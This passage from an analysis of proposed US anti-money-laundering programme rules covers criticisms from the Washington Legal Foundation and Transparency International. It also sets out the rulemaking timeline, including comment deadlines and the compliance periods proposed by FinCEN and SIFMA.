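The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) raises the opposite concern, that the new standard could give regulators more discretion even though it appears friendly to banks. Judging whether a programme is effective and produces useful information may be more subjective than checking it against clear rules. Both criticisms could be right, since a vague threshold might discourage examiners from pursuing moderate failures while leaving a bank unsure how they would judge a serious one.

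Transparency International asks a bank to show that new technology preserves or improves detection, but would not require it to keep its old system running alongside. It also asks supervisors not to judge the technology only by reductions in alerts, reports, staff or costs. This is a sensible test for machine-learning models, but it requires evidence on missed cases, which most banks lack.

Comments closed on June 9 for FinCEN's proposal and on September 8 for the Federal Reserve's. Neither proposal had become a final rule by late October, when Morrison Foerster reviewed them. FinCEN plans to give institutions 12 months to comply after it issues a final rule, while SIFMA wants 24, with the option to start sooner. On November 17, FinCEN also proposed separate changes to the checks that banks make on their customers (FDIC, 2026).
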